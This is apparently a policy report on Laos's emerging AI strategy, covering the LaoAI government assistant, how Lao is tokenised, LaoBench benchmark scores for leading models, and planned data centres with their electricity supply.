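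Laos has no reason to copy the goals of Vietnam, a much larger economy. Cambodia is a fairer comparison, because its planners also started with limited data, computing power and specialist staff. Its draft strategy provides for yearly action plans with performance indicators, quarterly monitoring and progress reports every six months, according to the OECD's entry on Cambodia's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). A government committee oversees the work with a working group from several ministries, and none of these measures needs a large budget.

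(Readers searching for the Lao text may find a "Draft National AI Strategy 2025–2030 (Version 5)" on a Lao open-data site. It appears to be the Cambodian draft, which has the same title and years.)

Laos already has a plausible body to take charge, the National Digital Transformation Committee, which the prime minister chairs. In June 2026 MTC and UDNP launched a project to improve coordination between ministries under this committee and to write a roadmap for digital government, including rules on governance and budgets. Xinhua's *Laos steps up efforts to accelerate digital transformation* (2026) lists fragmented systems and poor data sharing among the problems the project is meant to solve. The project covers digital government as a whole, and Xinhua does not link it to the AI strategy.

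UNESCO's recommendation allows for either a new AI council or an existing body. A council would work only on AI and could bring in academics and companies. But it would draw on the same few specialists as everyone else, and it would need the cooperation of ministries that have no particular reason to obey it. The existing digital committee has the prime minister's authority, which is probably worth more in the Lao system than a dedicated name. However, AI would have to compete for the committee's attention with digital identity, office software and everything else on its agenda. The committee still looks like the better choice for the first few years, perhaps with a small AI group underneath it. Neither MTC nor the cabinet has said which it prefers.

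### Acting broadly or building a few foundations first

Participants at the Vientiane roundtable split about evenly over how Laos should carry out such a broad plan. Some wanted to pursue many goals at once, and others wanted to finish a few before moving on to more. Orlowski says the benefits of the two approaches are hard to compare.

Supporters of a broad programme argued that it shows serious intent, builds momentum among companies and institutions, and supports international investment. The investment argument is somewhat persuasive because Laos depends on outside money. A donor interested in health and a company that sells farming technology could each find something to fund in a broad strategy, but would have less reason to fund a plan limited to databases and teacher training. A broad strategy also lets a ministry with a good project ready start without waiting for the others.

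Those in favour of sequencing argued that a short list of goals is more feasible and avoids overloading institutions. Only 1% of the workforce is in information and communications technology, which supports their argument. If the agriculture ministry wanted an AI service to advise farmers, for example, it would need digital farm and weather records, staff who can tell when the advice is wrong, and a rule about who is responsible if a crop fails. A health service would need its own records, staff and rule about responsibility. If nine ministries start at once, they will compete for the same people and probably build nine incompatible databases, which is the fragmentation that Burkhanov described.

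The strongest reply is that foundations take a long time to build and are hard to see. A minister cannot easily show the public a data standard, and a government may lose interest in a programme that has no visible results after three years. Planners also tend to misjudge which data they will need until someone tries to build something with it.

The roundtable's proposed compromise was to keep the policy vision broad but concentrate resources on three foundations: data infrastructure, a supply of skilled people and the capacity to govern AI. In practice this mostly favours building the foundations first, since a broad vision costs little and the government makes the real choice when it sets the budget. The compromise would also be difficult to keep to, because every ministry whose sector appears in the vision will have grounds to ask for money, and foreign partners will bring their own projects,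 as the Chinese companies did in health. Without a responsible body, nobody clearly has the authority to turn these requests and projects down.

Orlowski suggests early steps that would soften the objection about slow results. The government could update its data-protection rules for AI, which is cheaper than building anything. It could also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new systems under supervision, starting with low-risk work such as routine administration. A pilot would give officials an early result to present and help them learn which records were missing or unusable.

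"Data infrastructure" is the vaguest of the three foundations and potentially the most expensive. Orlowski's version is modest. Laos would digitise public records for a Lao-language dataset, agree on data standards, and look into sharing cloud services or computing power with other countries in the region to save money. The October outline also includes national data centres, and MTC has since discussed one of about 1 GW. If the ministry counts a project of that size as a foundation, the compromise does little to limit spending.

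The cabinet's September instructions lean towards the compromise, but the ones newspapers reported do not mention the capacity to govern AI, the third of the roundtable's foundations.

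## What is LaoAI, and what is known about how well it works?

LaoAI is an AI assistant that answers questions and writes text in Lao, Chinese and English. Anyone can use it through a phone app, and civil servants can also use it inside G-Chat, the government's messaging app. It very probably comes from a Lao-Chinese project unveiled in October 2025 as the Lao National Large Language Model. Its makers have not said publicly which model it uses or where it runs, and no test results or user numbers are public.

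### Which project LaoAI belongs to

In autumn 2025, Lao newspapers twice announced the country's first large-scale AI system, each time referring to a different project. On 9 September, the Faculty of Natural Sciences at the National University of Laos agreed with a company called SX Group to develop a Lao large language model and compile a standardised collection of text, the Lao Corpus, to train it on. The Laotian Times reported that the partners would share hardware, software and databases and run training programmes for students. No finished model or corpus from the agreement is publicly known.

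Five weeks later, on 14 October, ALO Technology Group and the China-Lao Information Communication Centre unveiled the Lao National Large Language Model in Vientiane. ALO's president, Thanousone Phonamat, thanked the Lao and Chinese governments for entrusting the work to ALO and the China-ASEAN Information Harbor, a company in Nanning, China. A prototype was already on trial, according to Vientiane Times' *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy*. Professors from the National University's Faculty of Letters were helping ALO with teaching material, which makes the two projects even easier to confuse.

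LaoAI is very probably part of ALO's project, although no official statement directly connects them. The best evidence is that both were described as gifts for Laos's 50th anniversary, and two separate national AI models for the same occasion would be an odd coincidence. *Nanning announces AI cooperation between Guangxi and 8 ASEAN countries* (2025), from the infrastructure news site Seetao, describes a "Laos National Model" that Guangxi and Laos developed together and opened to the public as an anniversary gift. Internet in Laos describes LaoAI, which officials presented in November 2025, as a gift for the same anniversary.

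The companies involved fit too. MWM's *LaoAI*, a third-party copy of the App Store listing, names Lao-China Digital Technology Co., Ltd. as the app's publisher. ALO built the first version of G-Chat with MTC's predecessor in 2020, The Laotian Times reported at the time, so it was an obvious partner for a second version with AI. It is unclear how ALO and Lao-China Digital Technology are connected.

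MWM gives the app's first release as 21 August 2025, almost eight weeks before ALO unveiled the national model. The app therefore existed before the official presentation in November. The developers may have released an early version for testing, or started with a different model, since they can replace the model behind an app without releasing a new app.

LaoAI reached government offices on 6 April 2026, when MTC launched G-Chat's second version with the assistant built in. Saleumxay Kommasith, now prime minister, attended the ceremony.

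### The underlying model and the servers

ALO is much more likely to have adapted an existing model than to have trained one from scratch. The app's screenshots show a "deep thinking" function working through a maths question, as is typical of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training such a model from scratch takes far more money and data than adapting one. Chinese developers offer several strong models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. Given ALO's partners, LaoAI is most likely based on one of these, but this is a guess from circumstances. The listing's phrase, "advanced AI models", could describe almost any AI model.

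The app is only 38 MB, far too small to contain a capable language model, so users' questions must be sent to a server. According to the listing, the app uses end-to-end encryption, which in an ordinary messaging app means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. With a chatbot, the recipient is the service itself, which has to decrypt a question to answer it. The encryption therefore protects questions in transit but does not hide them from whoever runs the server.

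The location of that server matters most for G-Chat. Santisouk justified the new version partly by the need to protect sensitive national data and rely less on foreign platforms, according to Vientiane Times' *Govt launches hi-tech communication platform* (2026). The original G-Chat ran on servers in a Lao government data centre. LaoAI may run there too, but a language model needs specialised chips that a messaging service does not. Another possible host is the cloud computing centre that the China-ASEAN Information Harbor established for Laos in 2018, though Xinhua Silk Road's description of the centre does not mention LaoAI. If a civil servant pastes a draft decree into the assistant, the text goes wherever the model runs, even if the chat messages are stored in Vientiane.

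### What officials can use it for

KPL's *Laos Unveils G-Chat v2, LaoAI to Secure and Modernise Public Communications* (2026) lists four functions for civil servants: summarising long reports, drafting official letters, answering questions about laws and regulations, and translating. At the launch, Santisouk urged every ministry and state organisation to use the system in its daily work.

An official who asks for a draft letter will normally read it before signing, and can check a doubtful summary against the original. Legal questions are riskier because the person asking usually doesn't know the answer. Without the text of the law, a language model can produce an article number that looks right but doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to search a database of laws first, give the model the relevant passages, and show the user the source next to the answer. MTC has not said whether LaoAI works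 this way.

Translation is harder to judge because the two reports differ. In April, KPL presented it as a professional-standard service. In July, Vientiane Times reported that developers were still improving the platform to support translation, article writing, news analysis, fake news detection and data trend analysis. The July list may describe a more advanced version for journalists, but it's safer to treat translation as available and of unknown quality, and fake news detection as planned.

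Detecting fake news is also the most difficult job on the list. A model can compare a claim with documents it has, but that won't show whether a bridge collapsed this morning unless someone reliable has reported it. Santisouk said LaoAI was built with official Lao-language data. Because the state controls the media in Laos, a detector trained on such data could easily flag reports as fake merely because they are unofficial.

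### Making a model work in Lao

Developers first need text, which ALO's project collects from the National Library, publishers and schools, with help from MTC and the education ministry's technology centre. Printed books need scanning, and someone has to correct the scanning errors and remove duplicates. A shortage of such text has long hindered research on Lao. When Lin, Fu and colleagues trained some of the early language models for Lao, described in *LaoPLM*, they had to build their own dataset for classifying Lao texts.

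If the library and publishers could supply 20,000 Lao books of 200,000 characters each, which is a generous assumption, the books alone would provide 4 billion characters, or roughly 1 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) at four characters per token. Developers of leading models use trillions of tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. A model trained mostly on laws, textbooks and official news may write a good letter from a ministry to a province but struggle with a farmer's voice message or southern speech. UNESCO's concern about dialects disappearing from Lao data applies here.

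The next step is to split the text into tokens. Computers store text as bytes, and in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Lao character takes three. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, which its developers usually build by joining bytes that often occur together in a large sample of text. If the sample contained hardly any Lao, the list will have no Lao words or syllables, and the tokeniser has to use single bytes instead.

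The phrase ພາສາລາວ (*phasa lao*, "Lao language") has seven characters of three bytes each, or 21 bytes. A tokeniser with no Lao vocabulary may split it into 21 tokens, while one that has both words in its vocabulary needs two. At one token per byte, 100 Lao characters can take up to 300 tokens. English averages about four characters per token, so 100 English characters take about 25.

The figure of 300 is a worst case. Every Lao character begins with one of only two pairs of bytes, so a tokeniser trained on even a little Lao will probably have joined those pairs, which reduces the count to about 200. Many recent multilingual models need even fewer tokens. The comparison is also based on the number of characters, and a Lao sentence may need more or fewer characters than its English translation.

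But the difference matters in practice, especially for an assistant meant to summarise long documents. A 30,000-character report would take up to 90,000 tokens in Lao and about 7,500 in English. A model that can handle 32,000 tokens at once could process the whole English report but little more than a third of the Lao one. More tokens also mean slower answers and higher running costs.

Lao writers don't put spaces between words, which causes a separate problem. Without spaces or context, the English "nowhere" could also be "now here". A tokeniser can easily join the end of one Lao word to the beginning of the next, and the model then has to learn to compensate for the mistake.

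Developers who adapt an existing model can add common Lao words and syllables to its token list. The model has not been trained on these new tokens, so the developers continue its training on Lao text. They usually mix in some English or Chinese, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose older abilities. Then they train it on example requests with good answers, ideally written by Lao speakers. For LaoAI, these might include a long report with its summary, or a request for a letter with the finished letter.

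Adaptation works because much of a model's knowledge carries over between languages. A model that has learned from English text how photosynthesis works mainly needs the Lao words to explain it. It can't learn the history of a Lao province that way, because few people have written about it in English. An adapted model should therefore do better on school science than on Lao history, and tests of general models have found roughly this pattern.

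### How well leading models handle Lao

*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of AI models in Lao. The team wrote its more than 17,000 items from Lao textbooks, legal documents and other local sources instead of translating an English test. Of these, 7,000 are public and cover the school curriculum, knowledge about Laos, and translation between Lao, Chinese and English. The researchers keep another 10,000 or so secret so that developers can't train on them, and use 500 open-ended prompts to test longer answers.

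They tested 14 models or model versions between October and December 2025. The table gives average scores across subjects on the public questions for some of these models.

| Model | School curriculum (% correct) | Knowledge about Laos (% correct) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 90 | 75 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 74 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88 | 73 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (open weights) | 86 | 67 | 30 |
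| DeepSeek-V3.2 thinking (open weights) | 85 | 69 | 28 |
| Ministral 8B (open weights) | 28 | 24 | 3 |
| Lao experts | 99 | 99 | not tested |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | not applicable |

BLEU measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is not a percentage of correct sentences, and a good translation that uses different words can score badly. For Lao, the score also depends on how software splits the text into words, so the researchers used the same word-splitting software on every model's output.

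In late 2025, the leading models were already useful in Lao, but they were clearly weaker on knowledge about Laos than on the school curriculum. The top score on Lao history and development was only 68%. The two large open models came close to the best closed ones on school subjects but scored five to eight points below GPT-5 on knowledge about Laos. Ministral, a much smaller model, did little better than guessing. A government that chose a small open model to save money could end up with one that has almost no ability in Lao.

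The results by subject are less encouraging for a civil service. Every model got its lowest translation score on texts about society and law, where even Gemini scored only 26, compared with 41 on international affairs. Gao and colleagues found that legal and administrative texts were among those with the most errors. On multiple-choice questions about Lao politics and law, GPT-5 scored highest, at 79%. Giving a model the text of the relevant law would probably help a lot, but what it learned in training is not reliable enough for legal advice.

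For the open-ended prompts, the researchers asked two AI models to choose between each system's answer and GPT-5's. Qwen3-235B won 46% of the comparisons when Gemini was the judge and 52% when another Qwen model was, which suggests the Qwen judge favoured its own family. Lao speakers agreed with the AI judges 84% of the time in a small check on 50 prompts, so the best open models probably wrote Lao almost as well as GPT-5.

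The expert score is remarkably high and needs some caution. Three Lao experts working without reference tools averaged at least 97% in every subject, from chemistry to border treaties. This shows that Lao specialists agree on the answers, but an ordinary civil servant would surely score lower. The model scores are also about a year old, and developers have since replaced the leading systems in the table with versions that probably handle Lao better.

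Evidence is lacking on how well regional models handle Lao. AI Singapore's SEA-LION and Alibaba's SeaLLM, both released in December 2023, include Lao among their languages, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Gao and colleagues tested neither, and the other Southeast Asian benchmarks they reviewed do not cover Lao. A developer's list of supported languages is weak evidence of quality, since it may only mean that the training data contained some Lao.

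### No public scores for LaoAI

LaoAI is not among the models in LaoBench either. This is surprising, because several of the researchers behind the benchmark, including the first author, work for the China-ASEAN Information Harbor, the company that Thanousone named as ALO's partner on the national model. The company was helping to test other firms' models in Lao in the same months that Laos presented its own. Perhaps the national model was too unfinished to test, or it scored poorly, or the researchers wanted to avoid evaluating a colleague's work. A suitable test already exists, and running a chatbot through 7,000 multiple-choice questions costs little.

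Public information on usage is also limited. MTC has not published how many officials have access to LaoAI, how often they use it, or how much time it saves them. MWM lists the public app with no downloads and no ratings, yet gives it a score of one out of five, which is inconsistent. The zeros appear to be missing data and should not count as evidence that nobody uses the app. The Apple App Store listing for the government messenger, *Lao G-Chat*, has a single rating, but civil servants told to use an app have little reason to review it.

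MTC could learn a lot from a small trial in which a few offices use LaoAI for some of their letters and summaries, staff write the rest without it, and MTC records the time taken and the errors that supervisors find. A lawyer could check a random sample of LaoAI's answers to legal questions. The results would also help those drafting the AI strategy decide which public services are ready for AI.

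### A national model or an adapted open one

Muhammad (2025) explains in *Building ASEAN's Voice in AI* that governments fund their own language models to make their economies more competitive, keep control of data and depend less on foreign systems. UNESCO warned Laos that dependence on foreign AI could threaten its sovereignty, economic resilience and cultural autonomy. These worries are reasonable for a small country whose language matters little to most technology companies. Lao users have no influence over whether a foreign firm drops their language or raises its prices.

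Training a model from scratch is a poor way to address most of them. Control of data depends on where a model runs and who can read the logs, so a document can be as safe with an open model on a Lao government server as with a national one. Open weights also offer some independence, since a foreign developer can't take back weights that Laos has already downloaded. A national model would still leave Laos dependent if it relied on a foreign partner for engineers and updates.

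Political bias in existing models is the best argument for training one from scratch. Internet Laos' *DeepSeek and Laos* (2025) cites tests by a US government centre that found censorship and Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek models, including versions the testers had downloaded and run themselves. Hosting a model locally keeps the data in Laos but doesn't remove these biases. Further training can change some of them, but only if someone tests for them in Lao, with questions about Lao history and relations with China as well as the usual sensitive topics. A model trained from scratch on official Lao text would also have biases, and the government may be less inclined to look for those.

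The evidence on performance favours adapting an existing model over building one from scratch. Qwen3-235B answered 86% of the school questions correctly before anyone in Laos had spent anything on improving it. A Lao team starting from nothing would have to recreate that general ability with far less text and money, and by the time it succeeded, the free models would probably have improved further.

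Muhammad argues for a third option, a shared regional model. Laos could contribute text and testers while richer neighbours paid for most of the computing, and MTC already knows AI Singapore from the October 2025 roundtable. But the model's developers would have to divide their attention between Lao and languages such as Indonesian and Vietnamese, which have many times more speakers. Laos could take part without depending on the result, because it could also use the same text to improve an open model at home.

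Good Lao text and good tests will remain useful after Laos replaces whichever model it uses. A clean, well-documented corpus can help adapt each new generation of models, and a test can show whether the change was worth making. The National University and ALO each have their own collection project, with no public plan to combine them. Copyright may be an obstacle, particularly for publishers' books, but laws, school materials and other government documents would be a sensible place to start.

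If LaoAI is an adapted model, the most useful test would compare it with the model it was adapted from. The China-ASEAN Information Harbor helped write LaoBench, so LaoAI's developers may have seen the questions, and a fair comparison would need new questions from people outside the project. If the adapted model did no better, Laos could use the original and spend the savings on Lao-language text.

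## Which green data centres are planned, and how far has each got?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Lao officials signed or announced six plans for data centres or AI hubs, several of which would run on renewable power. All six are still proposals, with no public sign of a concession, a loan or building work. The few small data centres already operating in Laos mostly host websites, email and government systems.

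### From an MoU to a working building

A data-centre project usually starts with an MoU between a company and a public body. In Laos the MoU often also permits the company to carry out a feasibility study, which has to establish where the building would stand, how much electricity it could get, who would pay to use it and what it would cost. Feasibility studies can be slow. One for a 307-hectare industrial park outside Vientiane, agreed in August, will take 24 months, according to Tourism Laos' *Laos Studies USD 1 Billion Vientiane-Lidu Industrial Park in Pakngum* (2026).

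If the results are good, the developer gets a licence to operate or negotiates a concession, a contract that gives it land or another public resource for a fixed number of years. The state owes the developer nothing substantial before this point. The developer then seeks financing. Lenders generally want to see land rights, a power contract and likely customers before they commit, so a signed loan is much stronger evidence of a project's progress than a signed MoU.

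Thailand has a project that is financed and under construction. Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026) reports that the data-centre operator Digital Edge and the power company B.Grimm Power signed an $880 million loan for a campus of about 100 MW near Bangkok. Construction was 40% complete when Kaohoon International's *BGRIM to Launch First Phase of BKK Data Center in November* appeared, and the companies planned to open half the campus in November 2026 and the other half in 2027.

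None of the six data-centre plans has reached the approval stage, and approval would not mean that the money had arrived. Vientiane Times' *Laos eyes data centres, AI in investment push* reports that the Lao government approved 34 projects in concessions and other controlled activities, worth US$8.5 billion in total, in the first seven months of 2026, while actual capital inflows were US$1.06 billion. Some of those inflows probably belong to projects approved in earlier years, so the figures don't give a completion rate.

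### Silicon Tech Park and the AI economic zone

The oldest plan is an MoU between MTC's National Data Center and a private company, Silicon Tech Park (Lao). State media report different signing dates. KPL's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project* (2025) gives 30 May 2025, and Vientiane Times' *Laos signs MoU to explore green energy-powered AI infrastructure* gives 2 June.

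Under the MoU, the partners would set up a pilot AI Innovation Centre to supply AI computing that runs on clean electricity. They would also study a special economic zone for AI, an area with its own investment rules, covering more than 150 hectares in the capital. The company's director, Kabin Somphongsayakun, called the project a "Green AI Data Center" and said at the signing ceremony that it would need significant investment, technical knowledge and international cooperation. This suggests the company did not have the money at the time.

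Neither report gives a deadline for the study, and eighteen months later no results are public. There is also no sign that the pilot centre has opened. The official investment portal, Invest Laos, lists five zones in the capital, including Saysettha and That Luang Lake, but no AI zone. The list is undated and wouldn't include a zone still under study, so it is only weak evidence about progress.

### The national data centre

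The name "National Data Center" refers to more than one thing. The National Data Center that signed with Silicon Tech Park is an office in MTC, and the state already owns two buildings with the same name. The "national data centre" that MTC began studying with the Phongsavanh Group, a Lao conglomerate with interests in banking, telecoms and fuel, would be a new facility.

MTC and the group signed their MoU on 26 June 2025. According to The Star's *Laos explores national data centre development to drive digital transformation*, it gave a subsidiary, Phounphonnakhone, six months to study the centre's site, design, technical specifications and cost, along with a national cloud and a system for exchanging data between government bodies. A deputy minister of public security, whose ministry runs the population register, attended the signing. The cloud would serve both Lao and foreign customers,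 according to *Laos to advance digital transformation with National Data Centre*, an article from Vientiane Times' advertorial desk. Both articles mention cheap energy as an advantage, but neither describes the centre as green.

The study was due in late December 2025. Its last publicly recorded activity was a seminar on 29 September, about halfway through the study period. Phounphonnakhone helped to pay for or organise the seminar and reported there on the signing of the MoU. Experts from the Vietnamese telecoms company VNPT described Vietnam's experience and a data exchange platform for the Lao population. Vientiane Times' *Ministry pushes for creation of National Data Centre and data integration* mentions no site, design or cost, but says that a lack of expertise and capital had slowed earlier efforts to build a national centre.

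Phounphonnakhone's project has probably stalled. A favourable study would normally lead to a concession or at least another ceremony, and almost a year has passed without either. The costs may have looked too high. A change of minister may also have contributed, since both 2025 MoUs date from when Santisouk's predecessor, Boviengkham Vongdara, was minister. Phounphonnakhone may still have finished the study and given it to MTC privately, as companies have good reasons to keep cost estimates confidential, especially during negotiations.

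About a month after the study was due, Sonexay told officials to establish an AI data centre. The instruction is best treated as a political request and not yet as a project. The published account of the speech includes no site, size, budget or sponsor, and no mention of either study. The Star reported that at the same meeting Keovisouk Solaphom, a deputy technology minister, listed data centres among the things Laos had already established. So Sonexay presumably wanted something beyond the existing ones, but it is unclear whether he meant the Phongsavanh centre, the Silicon Tech Park project or a new one.

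### The Menas Capital hub

On 3 February 2026, during a summit in Dubai, MTC signed an MoU on an "ASEAN Digital and AI Hub" with Menas Capital, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Despite the name, ASEAN was not a party to it. The Laotian Times says the aim is to link Laos to a regional digital and AI network, while Vientiane Times' *Govt, UAE firms ink deal on ASEAN AI centre* (2026) emphasises innovation and skills, but neither report mentions a data centre.

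*Laos and the UAE Forge Landmark Partnership* (2026), a press release on EIN Presswire, says the two sides saw an opportunity to promote investment in data centres running on Lao hydropower. It contains no commitment to a sum, site or date. It also names Saleumxay Kommasith as technology minister and as the representative of the Ministry of Technology and Communications in the signing, but he was deputy prime minister, and the Vientiane Times says he witnessed the signing. The mistake about his job makes the release weak evidence of what the parties agreed.

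The MoU is so far a general agreement to cooperate on AI, with data centres as one possible result. It may matter more now than it did in February, because Saleumxay has since become prime minister and knows the partner personally.

### The 1 GW "Lao Green AI Data Center"

The largest proposal is the least documented, and no sponsor, site or timetable is public. According to Internet in Laos, a commercial website, MTC proposed it in May 2026. The ministry was also studying how Thailand plans economic zones for AI at the time.

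It is probably a bigger version of the Silicon Tech Park project. Kabin had used almost the same name a year earlier, and Internet in Laos dates the feasibility work on it to May 2025, the month KPL says the Silicon Tech Park MoU was signed. If they are the same project, Laos has five plans, not six.

The site's planned capacity of 1 GW is doubtful. It would be about four and a half times the combined capacity of Vietnam's 41 commercial data centres, which was 221 MW in December 2025 according to the Vietnamese chamber of commerce, VCCI (2025). Vietnam's economy is far larger than Laos's. The telecoms group Viettel is spending about $666 million on a 60 MW centre near Hanoi. At the same cost per megawatt, 1 GW would cost about $11 billion, more than the total value of the 34 projects that Laos approved in the first seven months of 2026.

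Developers usually build large campuses in phases, so 1 GW might be a long-term maximum, with a first building of perhaps 20 or 50 MW. A phased plan would be more believable, but MTC has not publicly described one.

### Savan Nexus

Savan Nexus is the smallest proposal with a stated size and the most likely to be built. Internet in Laos, citing the Vientiane Times and the national chamber of commerce, reports that the campus would cover about 20 hectares in Zone C of Savan Park and start at 2 MW. It does not identify the developer. Two suppliers, the engineering company Comin Asia and the network equipment maker Nokia, attended the signing on 25 September and may hope to sell to the project, but their attendance does not show that either has a contract.

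Savan Nexus has the advantage of a site in an existing special economic zone, Savan Park, so the government doesn't need to create one first, as it would for the AI zone in Vientiane. Savan Park dates from 2008 and describes itself as the first special economic zone in Laos. It is on the Thai border, 8 km from Savannakhet's airport, and its developer is a joint venture that already has experience with industrial tenants.

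Two megawatts is small for a data centre but could be useful to Laos. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so even allowing for the power used by cooling, 2 MW could run well over a hundred of them, which is probably plenty for a Lao-language assistant used by the civil service. The building would need only a small part of the 20 hectares. The rest may be for later expansion, or for the offices and training rooms that the word "campus" implies.

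Internet in Laos's digests for Lao Digital Week and the following week report no progress on Savan Nexus or any other data-centre plan. The MoU is only about ten weeks old, so the lack of further news is weak evidence that work has stalled.

The table shows the last stage for which there is public evidence.

| Project | Date | Sponsor | Site | Size | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
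| AI Innovation Centre and AI economic zone | 30 May or 2 June 2025 | National Data Center (MTC), Silicon Tech Park (Lao) | Vientiane | Over 150 ha; no power figure | MoU for a feasibility study; no results public | KPL; Vientiane Times |
| National data centre | 26 June 2025 | MTC, Phongsavanh Group | For the study to choose | Not stated | Feasibility study due December 2025; no results public | The Star; Vientiane Times |
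| AI data centre | January 2026 | Prime minister's instruction | Not stated | Not stated | Before MoU | The Star |
| ASEAN Digital and AI Hub | 3 February 2026 | MTC, Menas Capital | Not stated | Not stated | MoU | Vientiane Times; The Laotian Times |
| Lao Green AI Data Center | May 2026 | MTC; no investor named | Not stated | About 1 GW | Proposal; feasibility work reported | Internet in Laos |
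| Savan Nexus | 25 September 2026 | Developer not named | Savan Park, Savannakhet | About 20 ha; 2 MW at first | MoU | Internet in Laos |

### The data centres Laos already has

The two state-owned National Data Centers are the core of the existing network. The company Global Digital Management Solutions (GDMS) runs a national cloud across them for public and private customers, according to Internet in Laos' *Laos as a Regional Data Center Hub* (2025). GDMS has also renewed its partnership with MTC for ten years. The earlier agreement covered marketing, but under the new one GDMS helps manage and upgrade the ministry's centre and its equipment.

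Laos arguably has a small green data centre already. The government's first "eco data center", in Vientiane, houses its computers in containers and has an energy-saving design. The Laotian Times' *Japan Tech Firms Start Lao PDR Data Center Project* reports that Toyota Tsusho, Internet Initiative Japan and Mitsubishi UFJ Morgan Stanley Securities used it for a demonstration project to measure how much the design reduces energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. The centre is probably one of the two National Data Centers.

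LaoDC is a private data centre in the village of Hatxaykhao. The Laotian Times' *Ground Broken at First Private Data Center in Laos* describes it as the country's first licensed private centre, offering web and email hosting and data backup to local businesses. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists it under *Lao Data Center* as renting out space, from part of a cabinet to a whole suite.

None of these descriptions gives a power capacity or mentions the specialised chips that large AI models need. The centres show that Lao organisations can keep servers running, with foreign help in at least one case. That experience is useful for a 2 MW data centre but much less useful for a 1 GW one.

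### What the 2026–2030 investment plan offers

The government's investment plan for 2026–2030 includes data centres and AI among its promising fields and gives priority to renewable energy, including solar and wind. Deputy finance minister Phonevanh Outhavong outlined the plan at an investment conference in August 2026.

As reported, the plan contains no tax holiday, electricity discount or land offer specifically for data centres. It promises all investors faster and more transparent approvals. It also calls for 636,178 billion kip of investment over five years, 64.4% of it from private investors, but does not specify data centres' share.

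The plan may make things harder for some sponsors. Officials intend to choose investors more strictly, based on their capital, technical ability and experience. Silicon Tech Park (Lao), which had said its project needed significant investment, would have to show where the money would come from. This seems sensible, because officials can spend years on MoUs with underfunded partners without anything being built.

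Other policies might help more. In October 2025 deputy energy minister Chanthaboun Soukaloun said the government wanted to move electricity from cryptocurrency miners to AI data centres, metals refining and electric vehicles, according to The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026* (2025). According to Internet in Laos, a 2016 decree also requires government agencies to use approved data centres in Laos and private companies to host their data in the country. The decree gives a small local centre some assured customers but does little for a 1 GW centre, which would have to find nearly all its customers abroad.

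Savan Nexus might also qualify for whatever terms Savan Park offers its other tenants, though no report says what a data centre would get.

### Inside the strategy or alongside it

No project is known to be part of the draft AI strategy. The October 2025 outline mentions national data centres, but Orlowski names no sponsor, site or project. The cabinet's reported September instructions don't name a project either.

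The projects' backers have linked them to other policies. MTC presented the Phongsavanh centre as part of a proposed National Digital Infrastructure Development Plan, and the Vientiane Times connected the Silicon Tech Park study to the national digital transformation strategy. Internet in Laos groups all the projects with the AI strategy, but says this is an interpretation and not evidence of one funded plan.

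The national data centre fits the outline best, since the draft already has a place for it and ministries would use it even without foreign customers. MTC could still add a list of projects when it revises the draft, and it has a reason to, because the cabinet has asked for conditions on investment. Until then, developers who call a data centre part of Laos's AI strategy are claiming more official backing than the public record supports.

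## Does Laos have the electricity and money for large data centres?

Laos could easily power a 2 MW data centre. A 1 GW centre would use about two-thirds as much electricity as the whole country does now, and building it would cost more than half of Laos's annual GDP. Laos generates far more power than it consumes, but most of that power already has a foreign buyer, and output drops in the dry season.

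### The argument for building in Laos

Data centres need a large, continuous and cheap supply of electricity. Vientiane Times argues that Laos's hydropower, along with new solar and wind farms, could help to provide it. In making the case for Laos, the newspaper also cites UN figures showing that companies around the world announced more than US$270 billion of data-centre investment in 2025.

Laos has large solar and wind potential. Smart City Korea's *Laos' New Energy Strategy and Opportunities for Korean Companies* gives the energy master plan's estimates of 82 GW for solar and 320 GW for wind, compared with about 11.6 GW of total generating capacity today. But these estimates are based on suitable land and weather, and nobody could finance more than a fraction of that capacity soon. The plan's projections are about 7 GW of wind by 2050 and 15.3 GW of solar by 2059.

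The government also plans to keep 20–30% of new generating capacity for low-cost supply at home, and to put industries that use a lot of power, such as data centres, near the plants. Laos is studying 16 more projects, totalling about 10,618 MW, for export to Vietnam, according to VietnamPlus' *Laos accelerates 47 power projects for export to Vietnam*. If developers built them all and Laos kept 20%, it would have about 2,100 MW for its own use. At the average output of today's plants, that is roughly 9 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours) a year, in theory enough for a 1 GW data centre. However, these projects are only at the study stage, and Vietnam wants the power too.

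Price is harder to judge because Laos has not published a tariff for AI data centres, but its electricity exports are a useful guide. They earned more than $2.6 billion in 2024, according to Soha's *Xuất 2,6 tỷ USD nhưng vẫn phải nhập 177 triệu USD*, and totalled 38 TWh, according to The Straits Times' *Lights out in Laos as electricity exports surge*. That is about 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or $540 million a year for a 1 GW centre. A much lower rate would attract developers, but Laos would earn less than it does from exporting the same power.

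### Who gets the electricity

Laos generated 251 TWh from 2021 to 2025 and exported 78% of it, according to a government report cited in CafeF's *Nhờ "báu vật" này, Lào tạo ra gần 12 tỷ USD*. About 11 TWh a year stayed in the country. I-TRACK Foundation's *Country Assessment Report Laos* (2026) puts domestic consumption at 11.6 TWh, apparently for 2023, with industry using 61% and households 24%.

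A data centre could not simply take over the exported power. The energy analyst Grant Hauber explains in the Straits Times report that most export plants have transmission lines dedicated to their foreign customers, with no connection to Lao consumers. The 600 MW Monsoon Wind farm, for example, has a 25-year contract with Vietnam's state utility. A former expert at Electricité du Laos (EDL), the Lao state utility, said none of the farm's power goes to Laos.

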